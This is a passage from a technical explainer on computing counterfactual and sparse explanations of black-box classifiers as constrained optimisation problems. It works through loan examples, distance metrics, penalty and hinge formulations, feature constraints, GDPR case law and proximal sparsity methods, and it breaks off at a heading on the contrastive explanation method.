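# Counterfactual and sparse explanations of black-box classifiers as constrained optimisation

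## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation explains a computer model's output by describing a slightly different input for which the model would have produced another output. In the standard example, a loan applicant learns that the bank's system turned her down on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted her on £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used that example to introduce their proposal in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, and Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, credit them with the idea. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, trace it further back, to work by David Martens and Provost on why a program sorts a document into one category and not another. Many different inputs would usually change the output,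 and finding the one that requires the least change is an optimisation problem. Much of the technical literature is about how to pose and solve it.

### A refused applicant

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a bank applicant who is 32 years old, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. The bank passes these three numbers, her features, to a classifier, a function that takes a list of features and returns one of a fixed set of classes, here "approve" or "refuse". Usually the function first computes a score, and the class depends on whether the score reaches a threshold. The classifier returns "refuse" for her record, which is the factual input, the input whose prediction needs explaining. "Approve" is the target class, the class that an altered record must receive. The bank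 advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. Her record with that balance and the same age and income is the counterfactual. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) distinguishes this data point from the counterfactual explanation, the sentence a person reads. A search algorithm may return only the data point, in which case someone still has to write the sentence.

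A counterfactual is valid if the classifier assigns it to the target class. Anyone with access to the classifier can check this by submitting the altered record. This makes the claim unusually easy to test, whereas a historian who writes that a war would not have started without a certain telegram cannot rerun the year. Fernández-Loría and colleagues emphasise this advantage, but they also warn that the result applies only to the bank's system and is not evidence about what makes people repay loans.

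Verma and colleagues call a classifier a black box when only its prediction function is accessible. A user can submit an input and read the predicted class, but cannot see the weights or rules that produced it. A bank may keep these secret, or publish them without making the model understandable, as with a neural network of ten million weights. An explanation of such a model is post hoc, meaning that someone constructs it after training, instead of building a model simple enough to read.

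### The definition and its three aims

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that gives an output, the variable values that led to it, and different values that would have led to a different output. They take the idea from philosophical work on knowledge. When a person would give up a belief if a certain fact were false, that fact helps explain the belief. Similarly, the applicant's low balance explains the refusal if a higher balance would have prevented it. In their account, the ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible and so describes the "closest possible world" with the other output. The abstract of the 2018 journal version of *Counterfactual explanations without opening the black box* refers only to a "close possible world", a weaker standard that is easier for practical methods to meet.

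They wanted such statements to help a person understand why a decision was made, to give grounds for contesting it, and to show what would have to change for a better result in future under the current model. They argued that none of these aims requires the person to understand the model's internal logic.

A single counterfactual will not always serve all three purposes. If the applicant learns that $14,000 would have been enough, and she has $15,000, she has found an error in the bank's records and can contest the refusal. If she learns that the bank would have approved her had she been ten years older, she understands more about the decision and may have a complaint, but she cannot change her age. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a man whom a system warns of a high heart-attack risk. It may be true that the system would have issued no warning for a woman, but this does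 not help him decide what to do. Researchers use the word recourse for actions that turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Wachter and colleagues conceded that a single counterfactual may depend on a fact that is correct and that the person cannot change, and they recommended offering several different ones.

### Importance scores

The main alternative to a counterfactual explanation is feature importance, which assigns each feature a weight for its contribution to the output. SHAP, a popular method, starts from default values, restores the actual values one feature at a time, and averages each feature's effect on the model's score over all possible orders. Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed a small example where these weights mislead. Three features each have the value 1, with 0 as the default. The score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, or 22, and the system decides "yes"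 whenever the score is at least 1. The SHAP weights are 6, 6 and 10, so A₃ looks most important, but it never affects the decision. If A₁ or A₂ is 1, the score is at least 1, and if both are 0, the score is 0 whatever A₃ is. The only counterfactual explanation is that resetting both A₁ and A₂ to 0 would reverse the decision. Applying SHAP to the decision instead of the score corrects the ranking, with weights of ½, ½ and 0. However, a different system, in which resetting either A₁ or A₂ alone would reverse the decision, has the same weights, so they don't show whether a person needs to change one feature or two. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in SHAP, because its designers built it to divide up a score, not to explain a decision.

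### The search as a picture

Finding a counterfactual means minimising an objective, the distance between the factual input and an altered one, under the constraint that the classifier assigns the altered input to the target class. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, give essentially this definition, with a general "cost" in place of distance, and report that it is still widely used.

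If we leave out age, we can plot the applicant as a dot on a chart, with an income of $50,000 on the horizontal axis and an account balance of $4,000 on the vertical axis. Suppose the bank approves anyone for whom twice the income plus three times the balance is at least $142,000. A straight line sloping down from left to right then separates the approvals above it from the refusals below it, which include the applicant. This line is the decision boundary, where the output switches from one class to the other. *ACE* (2025), which presents a sampling method for this search, describes the counterfactual as the point on the boundary closest to the factual input. Which point is closest depends on how we measure distance.

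Four distances are common. The ℓ0 distance is the number of changed features, ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. Here are four ways for the applicant to reach the line, with dollar amounts rounded to the nearest ten:

| Change to the record | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance +$10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
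| Income +$15,000 | 1 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Income +$4,620, balance +$6,920 | 2 | 11,540 | 8,320 | 6,920 |
| Income +$6,000, balance +$6,000 | 2 | 12,000 | 8,490 | 6,000 |

All four are valid. The bank's original advice is the best possible under ℓ1, the uneven rise in both features is best under ℓ2, and the equal rise is best under ℓ∞. Under ℓ0 the two single-feature changes tie, and a $40,000 rise in the balance would tie with them, because ℓ0 counts the features changed and ignores the amounts. *PACE* (2026) nonetheless minimises this count, while confining the search to a set of permitted inputs. Proximity means closeness under the chosen distance, and sparsity means how few features change.

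The definition runs into difficulty when several altered inputs tie as the nearest ones that change the prediction. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) point out in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* that the closest-world reading requires reasoning over all of these inputs, and they write the full explanation as alternatives joined by "or". On that reading, a program that returns a single point supplies one of the alternatives.

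The straight boundary makes the approved region convex, which means that a straight line between any two approved points passes only through approved points. The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances are also convex, so the applicant's distance to the midpoint of two inputs is never more than the average of the distances to those inputs. When the region and the distance are both convex, the search is easy because if no nearby approved point is closer to the applicant, the current one is a best answer. The ℓ0 count is not convex, so minimising the number of changed features is generally harder, even with a straight boundary.

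If the classifier also approves a small island of applicants below the line, with incomes between $53,000 and $54,000 and balances up to $5,000, the problem becomes non-convex. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, can produce such an island because it divides the chart into boxes. Günther and colleagues use a random forest to illustrate how irregular a boundary can be. An ℓ1 search that moves straight up from the applicant stops at the line, $10,000 away, where no small step improves the result, even though the edge of the island is only $3,000 from the applicant.

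An exact method returns a certified optimum, which is the nearest counterfactual together with a proof that no valid alternative is closer. A heuristic search comes without this proof. Most existing methods are heuristics, according to Artelt and colleagues, and they usually find a valid counterfactual that may or may not be the nearest. When it is not, the applicant is still told something true, but she does not learn that a $3,000 raise would have been enough.

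The nearest counterfactual is not necessarily the right one to give someone. Verma and colleagues draw two paths across a decision boundary, a short one that ends away from the training data and a longer one that stays among realistic cases. The endpoint of the short path could be a quirk of the classifier, like the tiny alterations that make an image classifier mislabel a photograph.

### What one point leaves open

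With the island in place, an applicant who gets a raise of $3,000 obtains the loan and one who gets a raise of $5,000 does not. Few people would guess this from the sentence "with an income of $53,000 you would have been approved". According to Günther and colleagues, an applicant who reads such advice is likely to assume that exceeding the suggested figure does no harm, and that the advice will still apply after small changes elsewhere in her record. For example, if she needs two years to save the $10,000, she will be 34 when she reapplies. She may also expect the same advice to hold for people much like her. The definition of a counterfactual guarantees none of this, because it covers only two points, the factual input and the altered one.

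Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) put the complaint mathematically in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the functions the bank might be using that agree with the prediction for this applicant, then keep only those that would also yield the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions form a less complex set, where complexity means, roughly, the ability to fit random noise. Counterfactuals fail this test over the space of differentiable functions, because a smooth function can pass through the two known points and still take almost any values elsewhere. They pass the test when the functions are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit on how fast the output can change. The group's 2026 paper proves that a counterfactual also becomes informative when the provider states a region around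 it in which the classifier still returns the target class, though that region may be too small to be useful.

This affects the three aims unequally. It most limits understanding of the model, because a single counterfactual for an arbitrarily complex classifier supports almost no general conclusion about it. A counterfactual can still help someone change a future decision, but only in a narrow case. An applicant whose record comes to match the stated one exactly will get the loan if the bank has kept the same model.

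### The legal duty to explain

Much of the interest in counterfactuals comes from European data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person who is subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers have disagreed about what this requires. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. The regulation mentions an explanation only in recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble, and they read Article 15 as calling for a general overview of the system. They proposed that organisations go beyond the legal minimum and offer counterfactuals.

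In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gave a customer "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated credit assessment worked and of its result. An Austrian mobile phone operator had relied on the assessment, by Dun & Bradstreet, to refuse her a contract worth €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it supplied made her credit look very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula and her value on each factor. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy her right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

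The Court wrote that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to inform the person of the extent to which a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also uses "could", so the Court permits counterfactual explanations but does not require them. The passage does not mention the smallest variation, the number of features involved or whether the person could bring the change about. A lender might plausibly comply with a nearest counterfactual, or with a short table of what-ifs produced without optimisation. The Court also wanted the person to be able to understand which of her personal data the system had used, and a sparse counterfactual that names only her account balance would not show this.

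## The objective, the constraints and the distance

Searching for a counterfactual requires deciding how to measure distance, how strictly to enforce the target class, and which altered inputs to allow. Each decision can change the resulting counterfactual, even for the same classifier and person.

### The constrained form

Write x for the factual input, x′ for an altered input, f for the classifier and d for the distance. In the constrained form of the problem, the target class is a hard requirement:

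minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = target class and x′ ∈ A(x)

Here A(x) is the set of altered inputs that the search may consider for this person. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) uses this form for credit decisions, but replaces the distance with a general cost, which must be zero for no change and must not fall as a change gets larger. *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Röber and Birbil, 2022) also writes the model's prediction into the problem as a constraint. If the model predicts a number instead of a class, the prediction must pass the desired value by a fixed amount.

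In this form, a candidate with the wrong output is rejected, however close it is to the original input. An exact solver either returns the nearest permitted counterfactual or reports that none exists.

A nearest approved input exists if the bank approves scores of 0 or more, but may not exist if it approves only scores strictly above 0, because from any approved input one can usually move a little closer to the original. Requiring the score to be at least some small fixed amount above 0 removes the problem. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (Salazar, Denton and Salleb-Aouissi, 2022) deals with linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the training examples on either side. The paper requires the counterfactual to reach a score of 1 on the target side, rather than 0, so that a small disturbance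 doesn't change its class.

### The penalised form

The penalised form drops the hard requirement and adds a cost for missing the target. Wachter and colleagues proposed this version:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula f is the model's numerical score, y′ is the desired score and λ is a positive weight. If f(x′) differs from y′ by any amount, maximising over λ makes the first term arbitrarily large. The objective is finite only when f(x′) equals y′, so the formula taken literally is the constrained problem with the score fixed at y′.

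Because a computer cannot use an infinite λ, Wachter and colleagues minimise for one value of λ, raise it, and minimise again until the score is close enough to the target. This is convenient because ordinary training software can do each round. Training a neural network adjusts its weights to reduce an error on fixed data, whereas here the optimiser adjusts the data and leaves the weights fixed. They used Adam, a standard training algorithm, and reported that any optimiser able to train the classifier seemed to work equally well.

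An example with one feature shows why λ has to rise. Suppose changing the feature by δ gives a score of 3δ − 6, and the bank approves at 0. The right answer is δ = 2. The penalised objective is λ(3δ − 6)² + |δ|, and for positive δ its slope is 6λ(3δ − 6) + 1. The slope is zero when 3δ − 6 = −1/(6λ). The score is therefore 1/(6λ) below the boundary, and δ is 1/(18λ) below 2.

| λ | Best δ | Score |
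|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | −6 |
| 0.1 | 1.444 | −1.667 |
| 1 | 1.944 | −0.167 |
| 10 | 1.994 | −0.017 |

For any λ up to 1/36, changing nothing minimises the objective. Above that value, the score moves towards 0 but never reaches it, because a squared penalty is almost flat near its minimum and the last part of the move would reduce the penalty by less than it adds in distance. An applicant with a score of −0.017 is still refused. One remedy is to set the target slightly past the boundary. With a target score of 0.1, the solution crosses 0 once λ exceeds about 1.67. Whatever the target, it makes sense to run the result through the classifier before showing it to anyone.

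Starting with a very large λ would shrink the gap at once, but when there are several features, the distance term would have almost no influence on the early steps. The optimiser would move to some point on the boundary, however far away, and then move along the boundary very slowly. Raising λ in steps lets the distance term influence the search from the beginning. It does not protect against local minima, so Wachter and colleagues also restarted the search from several random points.

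### Squared loss and hinge loss

A squared penalty can also produce a larger change than necessary when the target is a class label, coded 1, and the model returns a probability. Suppose the score in the example passes through the usual logistic curve, so that a score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5. Minimising λ(probability − 1)² + |δ| with λ = 100 gives δ ≈ 3.05 and a probability of about 0.96. The applicant would have to make a change about 1.5 times as large as the bank requires.

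In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, which introduced the widely used DiCE software, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) object that squared and absolute losses keep rewarding improvements in the score after it is good enough. They instead use a hinge loss, which falls linearly as the score improves and is zero once the score is good enough.

In the one-feature example, the simplest hinge objective is λ · max(0, 6 − 3δ) + |δ|. Each unit of change adds 1 to the distance term and removes 3λ from the hinge term until the score reaches 0. The minimum is therefore at δ = 2 if λ is greater than 1/3, and at δ = 0 if λ is smaller. A finite weight is enough, but the threshold of 1/3 depends on the slope of this score, so someone facing a black box won't know it in advance. DiCE uses max(0, 1 − score) when the target class is 1, where the score is the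 model's raw output before its conversion to a probability. This term becomes zero only at a score of 1, or a probability of about 0.73. In the example it would return δ ≈ 2.33, which is slightly farther than necessary but safely past the decision boundary.

Recent work uses the same idea in longer objectives. In *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026) use a hinge term that penalises how far the most probable other class leads the target class, which also works for more than two classes. They add penalties for distance, the number of changed features, implausible combinations of values and similarity between the counterfactuals in a set. They scale these four to roughly 0 to 1 and weight them equally by default. They say the hinge term guarantees the change of class, but a penalty with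 a finite weight can't do that alone. Suppose there are ten features, every weight is 1, and the target class trails by 0.05. Changing one feature adds 0.1 to the objective through the count of changed features, so leaving the input unchanged can score better than crossing the boundary.

### Three distances on one linear classifier

For a linear classifier, we can find the nearest counterfactual by hand. Suppose three features have weights (3, 2, 1), the current score is −6, and approval requires a score of at least 0. Changing the features by (a₁, a₂, a₃) is valid if 3a₁ + 2a₂ + a₃ is at least 6.

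Under the ℓ1 distance, the sum of absolute changes, one unit of change adds at most 3 to the score, and only if all of it goes to the first feature. The applicant needs to gain 6, so the shortest valid change is (2, 0, 0), with length 2.

Under the ℓ2 (straight-line) distance, a step of a given length raises the score most when it points in the direction of the weights, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The gain per unit of length in that direction is √(3² + 2² + 1²) = √14 ≈ 3.74, so the shortest valid change has length 6/√14 ≈ 1.60. This change is a multiple t of the weights (3, 2, 1) and adds 14t to the score. Setting 14t = 6 gives t = 3/7 and a change of about (1.29, 0.86, 0.43).

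The ℓ∞ distance counts only the largest change to any single feature. If no feature changes by more than m, the score can rise by at most 3m + 2m + m = 6m. So m must be at least 1, and the only valid change of that size is (1, 1, 1).

All three changes bring the score to exactly 0, and nothing in the classifier favours one of them.

### Units and scaling

These answers also depend on the units. Suppose the bank records the first feature in units a tenth of the size. Its values become ten times as large and its weight drops from 3 to 0.3, so the bank makes the same decisions. But the old change of 2 is now a change of 20, so the nearest counterfactual under ℓ1 becomes a rise of 3 in the second feature.

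The usual solution is to divide each feature's change by a measure of how much that feature varies in the data. Changing the units then multiplies both quantities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Two such measures are the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median. For example, five incomes of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40, in thousands of dollars, have a standard deviation of about 7 and a MAD of 5. If the richest person earns 400 instead, the standard deviation rises to about 149 but the MAD is still 5. A raise of $10,000 then counts as 2 units under the MAD but only 0.07 under the standard deviation, so with the standard deviation, one very high income makes large raises count as tiny changes for everybody.

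If more than half of the values in a column are identical, as with a yes/no feature that is mostly "no", the MAD is zero and dividing by it fails. Mothilal and colleagues use the MAD only for continuous features. For a categorical feature, they count a distance of 1 if the category changes and 0 if it doesn't.

Ustun and colleagues measure changes to features in population percentiles instead. Their cost for auditing a classifier is the largest percentile shift in any feature. A cost of 0.25 means that every way to reverse the decision requires moving some feature by at least 25 percentiles. For advice to individuals, they propose a logarithmic cost that makes changes harder near the top of the range. Going from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income costs about 0.69, and going from the 50th to the 55th costs about 0.11. These are absolute values, because the formula as printed gives an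 increase a negative cost. Salazar and colleagues take absolute values and add a matching term for the bottom of the range, so that falling from the 10th percentile to the 5th is as hard as rising from the 90th to the 95th.

All of these scales measure how people differ from one another, which is at best a rough guide to how hard it is for one person to change. Mothilal and colleagues point out that a new degree is hard to get however common degrees are. By default, Ustun and colleagues treat a given percentile shift as equally difficult in every feature, but they suggest that an expert could set the relative difficulties. That seems sensible, though the "nearest" counterfactual would then depend partly on the expert's judgement.

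### The law-school and diabetes experiments

Wachter and colleagues ran into most of these problems in their own experiments. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They then asked what changes to a student's data would bring the predicted grade to exactly 0, the average. For students above the average, the counterfactual therefore describes a worse record.

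With plain Euclidean distance, some of the results were nonsense. Race is coded as 0 or 1 in the data, but in an early version of the paper the search returned race values of −0.65, 2.02, 0.49 and 0.53 for the four students shown. The final version, from March 2018, shows five students, with race values between −1.0 and 0.9 and GPAs between −1.6 and 8.4. GPAs can't be negative, and American GPAs normally stop at about 4.

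Restricting race to the range from 0 to 1 would still have allowed the fractions, so Wachter and colleagues ran the search twice, with race set to 0 and then to 1, and kept the closer result. The GPA problem came from scale. GPAs span a few points and exam scores span dozens, but a Euclidean search counts a one-point change in either as the same distance. In the early version, a student with a GPA of 3.3 and an exam score of 30.5 had a counterfactual with a GPA of 4.4 and an exam score of 31.2. After Wachter and colleagues rescaled by the standard deviation, the counterfactual kept the GPA at 3.3 and raised the exam score to 33.0.

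The final version adds an ℓ1 distance divided by the MAD, and under that distance the GPA doesn't change for any of the five students. It also gives a formula for the rescaled Euclidean distance that divides each squared difference by the standard deviation rather than the variance, which reduces the effect of the units without removing it. Dividing the ℓ1 distance by the MAD does remove it. Even with rescaling, the search still returned values such as 0.1 and 0.2 for race when it could treat race as continuous. Only the two separate runs gave real categories.

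The early and final versions differ most on whether race affects the prediction. In the early version, when race was restricted to 0 or 1, the search never suggested changing it, which Wachter and colleagues called a coincidence. All four students in that version had race coded 0, and a reader could easily have concluded from them that race did not matter. The final version includes two Black students, coded 1, and the counterfactuals for both change their race as well as their exam score. One reads "If your LSAT was 33.5, and you were 'white'", followed by the average predicted score. Wachter and colleagues take this as showing that the prediction depends on race.

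Wachter and colleagues' second experiment used medical records of women of Pima heritage and a similar network that returned a risk of diabetes between 0 and 1. The final version of the paper lists eight inputs, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, while the early version gives the number as ten. They looked for changes that would give a risk score of 0.5, using the ℓ1 distance (divided by the MAD, according to the final version) and keeping every variable within its range in the training data. Two of the three published counterfactuals change only the insulin level two hours after a test, to 154.3 and 169.5. The third changes insulin and plasma glucose. All three give a score of 0.51, slightly above the target. The women's original scores are not listed beside these results, but a woman who started above 0.5 would still be on the same side of it, as in the one-feature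 example. The experiment shows that explanations of a nonlinear model can be short, though three cases are too few to show how often they are.

### Limits on what may change

Capping a variable and fixing race at 0 or 1 are both ways of defining the permitted set A(x). Most limits of this kind take one line each:

| Limit | Constraint | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | lower limit ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ upper limit | income at most $200,000 |
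| Fixed feature | x′ⱼ = xⱼ | place of birth |
| One-way change | x′ⱼ ≥ xⱼ | level of education |
| Whole numbers | x′ⱼ ∈ {0, 1, 2, …} | number of credit cards |
| One-hot category | each x′ⱼ is 0 or 1, and the group sums to 1 | rents, owns or lodges |

The constraint in the last row applies to one-hot encoding. Classifiers work on numbers, so programmers often replace a category such as housing with one column per option, putting 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Without the constraint, a search could return someone with 0.6 for renting and 0.4 for owning, or with 0 for both. Salazar and colleagues and Maragno and colleagues both include the sum rule.

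In the linear example, suppose the first feature can rise by at most 1. The best ℓ1 change is then (1, 1.5, 0), with a length of 2.5 instead of 2. If the second feature must also move in whole numbers, the best permitted change is (⅔, 2, 0), with a length of about 2.67. Rounding the earlier solution doesn't find this change, since (1, 1, 0) leaves the score at −1 and (1, 2, 0) is valid but has a length of 3, so the search has to include the whole-number constraint from the start.

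Ustun and colleagues search for counterfactuals with an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each feature that can change, they list the permitted changes, including "no change", and assign each a variable that is either 0 or 1. Exactly one variable per feature must equal 1. They leave out impossible changes, such as losing a PhD or holding half a credit card. Each change's contribution to the objective is calculated beforehand, so it can be any function of the change. The requirement that the decision flips is still a linear constraint. Further rules are easy to add, such as allowing at most one feature in a certain group to change.

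One can also discourage changes without forbidding them. Salazar and colleagues give each feature a weight in the distance and suggest an infinite weight for something like family history. With a large but finite weight, the search will still change the feature if every alternative has a greater weighted distance. Bobek and colleagues combine the two approaches in a search that discards candidates that break hard constraints, such as an expert's bounds or a ban on changing a feature, and penalises milder violations.

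Maragno and colleagues show what the constraints do by adding them one at a time on a standard set of German credit records. With only validity, valid categories and the ℓ2 distance, the counterfactual had a negative credit amount. Limits on individual features made the results more realistic, but one counterfactual still changed only the person's age. Preventing unlikely combinations of values requires a different kind of constraint, based on where real data lie.

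### When no permitted change exists

Constraints can rule out every counterfactual. Suppose that in the linear example the first feature is fixed, the second can only fall and the third can rise by at most 5. The highest score this applicant can reach is −1, so no permitted change leads to approval. An exact solver can prove this for the constrained form. If a penalised search failed, the user would not know whether the cause was the constraints, the weight λ or the optimiser.

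Ustun and colleagues use such proofs to audit classifiers. In one test on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, they let people change only their spending, payments and education, and education could only rise. Some versions of the model gave everyone a way to get approved and others did not, although their accuracy was similar. The researchers traced the irreversible refusals to a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. Replacing it with a record of recent defaults would let people recover.

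A proof that someone has no way to gain approval depends on the limits set on how far each feature can change. Ustun and colleagues show that without such limits, everyone could gain approval from a linear classifier that used at least one feature people can change. An auditor who sets tight limits on income may therefore wrongly conclude that someone has no options when a large raise would get them approved. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits, since unrealistic changes will then have very high values of the cost function.

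They also criticise Wachter and colleagues' method because it can advise people to change something they cannot change, as its advice to the two Black law students shows. Their second criticism, that the method considers only changes found between pairs of people in the training data, does not match the published procedure, which adjusts the input freely.

The criticism of counterfactuals that change race applies only to those meant as advice, since such a counterfactual could also help a student contest the prediction. A lender or regulator can run one search that lets race vary, to check the model, and another that holds race fixed, to advise the applicant.

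## Limiting how many features change

Even with limits on individual features, a valid counterfactual can alter every feature that is allowed to change. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes methods that prioritise sparsity from methods that prioritise proximity and accept many changes if their total size is small. Many methods combine the two aims, assuming that people find short explanations easier to use. They either add a term to the objective that favours few changes or cap the number of changes.

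### Penalties and caps

Write δ for the change, x′ − x. The linear classifier used earlier has weights (3, 2, 1) and a current score of −6, so a change is valid if 3δ₁ + 2δ₂ + δ₃ is at least 6. Suppose the first feature can rise by at most 1 and the other two by at most 3 each. Five common ways of asking for few changes then give three different answers:

| Method | What it minimises or requires | Best valid change |
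|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 penalty | number of changed features | (0, 3, 0) |
| Cap | at most one changed feature | (0, 3, 0) |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | (1, 1.5, 0) |
| ℓp with p = ½ | sum of the square roots of the absolute changes | (0, 3, 0) |
| Elastic net | 0.1 × sum of absolute changes + sum of squared changes | (1, 1.21, 0.58) |

Only the second feature can bring the score to 0 by itself, because it can add 2 × 3 = 6 and the others can add at most 3 each. Minimising the number of changed features therefore gives (0, 3, 0), with a total change of 3. Minimising the ℓ1 norm still gives (1, 1.5, 0), with a total change of 2.5.

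A pure ℓ0 penalty ignores the size of the changes, so it makes sense to combine it with a distance. *ElliCE* (2026) does this when it searches a set of existing records for the nearest counterfactual, adding C to the ℓ1 distance for each changed feature. In the example, the single-feature change has a total distance of C + 3 and the two-feature change has 2C + 2.5, so the single-feature change is nearer when C is above 0.5.

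A user who sets such a penalty does not know in advance how many features will change. A cap limits the number directly, but it may rule out every solution. If the second feature could rise by only 2.9, no single change would be enough, so a cap of one would allow no solution, whereas the penalty would lead to a two-feature change.

The ℓp penalty with p between 0 and 1 adds up |δⱼ|ᵖ over the features. Each further unit of change in the same feature adds less to the penalty than the one before, so the penalty is lower when the change is concentrated in a few features. With p = ½, the change (0, 3, 0) has a penalty of √3 ≈ 1.73, and (1, 1.5, 0) has a penalty of 1 + √1.5 ≈ 2.22. The single-feature change has the lower penalty for any p below about 0.79. As p approaches 0, every nonzero change adds about 1, so the penalty approaches the number of features changed. The drawback is that the penalty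 is not convex when p is below 1.

The elastic net adds the squared ℓ2 distance to an ℓ1 penalty. Squaring penalises one large change more than several small ones with the same total, so the result here changes all three features. The third feature stays unchanged only if the weight on the ℓ1 penalty rises from 0.1 to 3.

### When ℓ1 leaves features unchanged

Under the ℓ1 distance, the first tiny change to a feature adds as much to the distance per unit as any later change, so a feature that affects the score too little per unit of change keeps its original value. Under the squared distance, the first tiny change adds almost nothing, so every feature with any influence on the score moves a little.

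With a linear classifier, the ℓ1 solution changes the feature with the largest weight until it reaches its limit, then moves on to the next largest. One feature is enough when there are no limits, but limits can make the number of changed features very large. If the first feature in the example were replaced with 100 features, each with weight 3 and a limit of 0.02, changing all 100 to their limits would add 100 × 0.02 × 3 = 6 to the score, for a total change of 2. Using only the feature with weight 2 would require a change of 3, so the ℓ1 solution changes 100 features instead of one.

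Diminishing returns have a similar effect even without limits. Suppose approval requires √δ₁ + √δ₂ to reach 2. Changing only one feature takes 4 units, while changing both takes 1 unit each, so minimising ℓ1 changes both. This weakness is also known outside explanation research. Li and Lin write in *Accelerated Proximal Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Programming* that ℓ1 and its matrix counterpart can promote simple solutions "only under very limited conditions".

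The number of features changed also depends on the penalty weight and the solver. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) compares two exact algorithms with two variants of ROAR, an earlier gradient-based method, on logistic regression models. All of them changed more features as the penalty weight fell. At very small weights, ROAR appeared to change every feature, while the exact algorithms changed no additional features on small-business data and one or two more on German credit data. One likely reason is that ordinary gradient steps rarely make the change to a feature exactly zero.

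Adding a count of changed features to the loss does not guide a gradient-based optimiser towards changing fewer features. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) includes such a count in a loss minimised with Adam, and treats a feature as changed if it has moved by at least a small amount ε. The count stays constant except where a feature crosses ε, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The count can still affect what happens at the end of a run, because the program adds random noise to the changed features and starts again if the total loss is above a set threshold.

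### The proximal step

Proximal methods handle a sparsity term without needing its slope. They split the objective into a smooth part, such as the classification loss and the squared distance, and the sparsity term g. An ordinary gradient step on the smooth part produces a proposed change v. The proximal step then replaces v with

the δ that minimises g(δ) + ‖δ − v‖² / (2σ)

where σ is the step size. Parikh and Boyd (2013), in *Proximal Algorithms*, describe the result as a compromise between minimising g and staying near v. If g is a sum over features, each feature can be handled separately. If g is 0 inside a permitted set and infinite outside it, the step becomes a projection, which moves v to the nearest permitted point. Parikh and Boyd restrict their account to convex functions. The same formula works for ℓ0 and a cap, but sometimes several points tie for the minimum.

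Take the proposal v = (2, 0.6, −0.3), and let β be the weight on the penalty, with βσ = 0.5. The methods treat it differently:

| Method | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (soft thresholding) | move each change towards 0 by βσ = 0.5, stopping at 0 | (1.5, 0.1, 0) |
| ℓ0 (hard thresholding) | keep changes of at least √(2βσ) = 1 and drop the rest | (2, 0, 0) |
| ℓp with p = ½ | drop changes below about 0.94 and shrink the rest slightly | (1.81, 0, 0) |
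| Cap of two | keep the two largest changes | (2, 0.6, 0) |

The hard threshold comes from comparing two penalties. Keeping a change adds β to the objective, and dropping a change of size v adds v²/(2σ), so keeping the change is better if v² is greater than 2βσ. If they are equal, both choices are optimal, as *ℓ0 Factor Analysis* (2024) notes, and a program needs a rule for breaking the tie. Soft thresholding also takes 0.5 off the large change, although this does not reduce the number of features that change.

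Combining a cap with limits on each feature requires more care. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, 2019) solved this case for attacks on image classifiers. The method first clips every proposed change to its limit. It then calculates how much closer each clipped change comes to the proposal than leaving that feature alone, and keeps the changes with the largest gains, up to the cap.

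Suppose the proposal is (3, 2, 1), the limits are (1, 3, 3) as before, and only one feature may change. Clipping gives (1, 2, 1). The gain for the first feature is 3² − (3 − 1)² = 5, and the gains for the others are 4 and 1, so the projection is (1, 0, 0). Choosing the largest clipped change would give (0, 2, 0), which is farther from the proposal. However, (1, 0, 0) only raises the score to −3. The projection does not use the classifier, so the gradient steps must change the class.

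### The contrastive explanation method

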